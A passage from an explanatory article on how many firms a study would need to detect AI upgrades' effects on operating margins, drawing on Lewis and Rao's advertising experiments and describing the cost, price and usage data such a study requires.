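The true effect may also be smaller than 0.2 points. Under the assumptions used earlier for the median firm in the finance chiefs' survey, AI's entire effect on revenue per worker in 2025 would raise operating margin by about 0.12 points, before AI costs. Detecting an effect that small would require about 27,000 firms per group.

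Researchers can reduce the number of firms needed by combining several years. Four yearly comparisons with the same effect would need about 2,450 firms per group if the changes in each firm's margin were independent, but they usually aren't, because a bad year is often followed by a recovery. Measuring a narrower outcome reduces the number more. If customer service payroll as a share of revenue varied by only 1 percentage point a year, and the upgrade cut it by 0.2 points, about 390 firms per group would be enough. That would show a cost saving, though the firm could still lose it through lower prices.

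Advertising has the same problem. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 large experiments with US retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of people. Even so, the median confidence interval for return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment could not distinguish a large profit from a large loss.

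An earlier version, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why. In a typical campaign, ads costing 14 cents per person had to raise sales by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. But average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss such an effect about three times out of four.

In the invented example, the effect on margins is 4% of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.5% for the advertising campaign, so it would be easier to detect with the same sample size. But a researcher soon runs out of companies, while an advertiser can add another million people. Lewis and Rao's experiments were also randomized, so their main problem was chance, whereas a cross-firm study could also be biased. Exposure to the upgrade would explain only about 0.04% of the variation in margin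 changes, so a hidden difference between the groups that explained just as little could double the estimate or cancel it out.

### Reading the results

An upgrade can be useful even if margins stay flat, so a researcher also needs data on costs and prices. The table shows how these data help separate the possible explanations.

| Cost per unit at exposed firms | Their prices | Their margins | Likely explanation |
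|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hold | Rise | The upgrade raised profit |
| Falls | Fall by a similar amount | Barely change | Customers received the gain |
| Holds, though work takes fewer hours | Hold | Barely change | Workers or the AI supplier received the gain, or the freed time went unused |
| Holds, as do hours and sales | Hold | Barely change, within a narrow interval | The upgrade did not raise profit |
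| Any change | Any change | Rise before the release, or after placebo releases too | Something else raised profit |

An upgrade can also raise profit by increasing sales. In that case, revenue grows at exposed firms, but unit costs may not fall. If the claim is true, margins or total operating profit should rise most at firms that actually switched, and should rise more after releases that brought larger improvements.

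A result near zero counts against the claim only if the confidence interval is narrow and the firms have had enough time to reorganize their work. For example, an estimate of 0 with an interval from −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points is consistent with an upgrade that adds 0.5 points to margins, which would be a large gain for most firms.

Pass-through is easiest to see by comparing industries. Competing firms often have to charge similar prices whether or not they have upgraded, so comparing firms in the same market would miss a price cut they all made. The researcher should also check whether prices fell more in industries where the new model was most useful.

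### The data it would take

A good study needs data on which model version each firm used, for which tasks, and from what date. It also needs each firm's AI spending, payroll, hours worked, sales prices and quantities, and audited accounts. It should also record how the model fits into each firm's workflow, because a firm where the model drafts replies for staff to send may gain less than one where the model sends them directly.

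Different organizations already hold parts of the data needed for this test. Ropele and Tagliabracci linked a survey on AI to Italian firms' balance sheets and employee records, but the survey did not record model versions. Borri and colleagues used OpenRouter data, which include each user's requests, tokens and spending by model version and day. Those users are anonymous, so nobody can match them to company accounts.

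A national statistics office could match AI suppliers' usage records to firms' tax and payroll data. With firms' consent, suppliers could send the records with company registration numbers, and the office could publish only totals. Large companies should report the figures by division where possible. If a firm upgrades a support department that accounts for 2% of its costs, even a 10% saving there cuts its total costs by only 0.2%.
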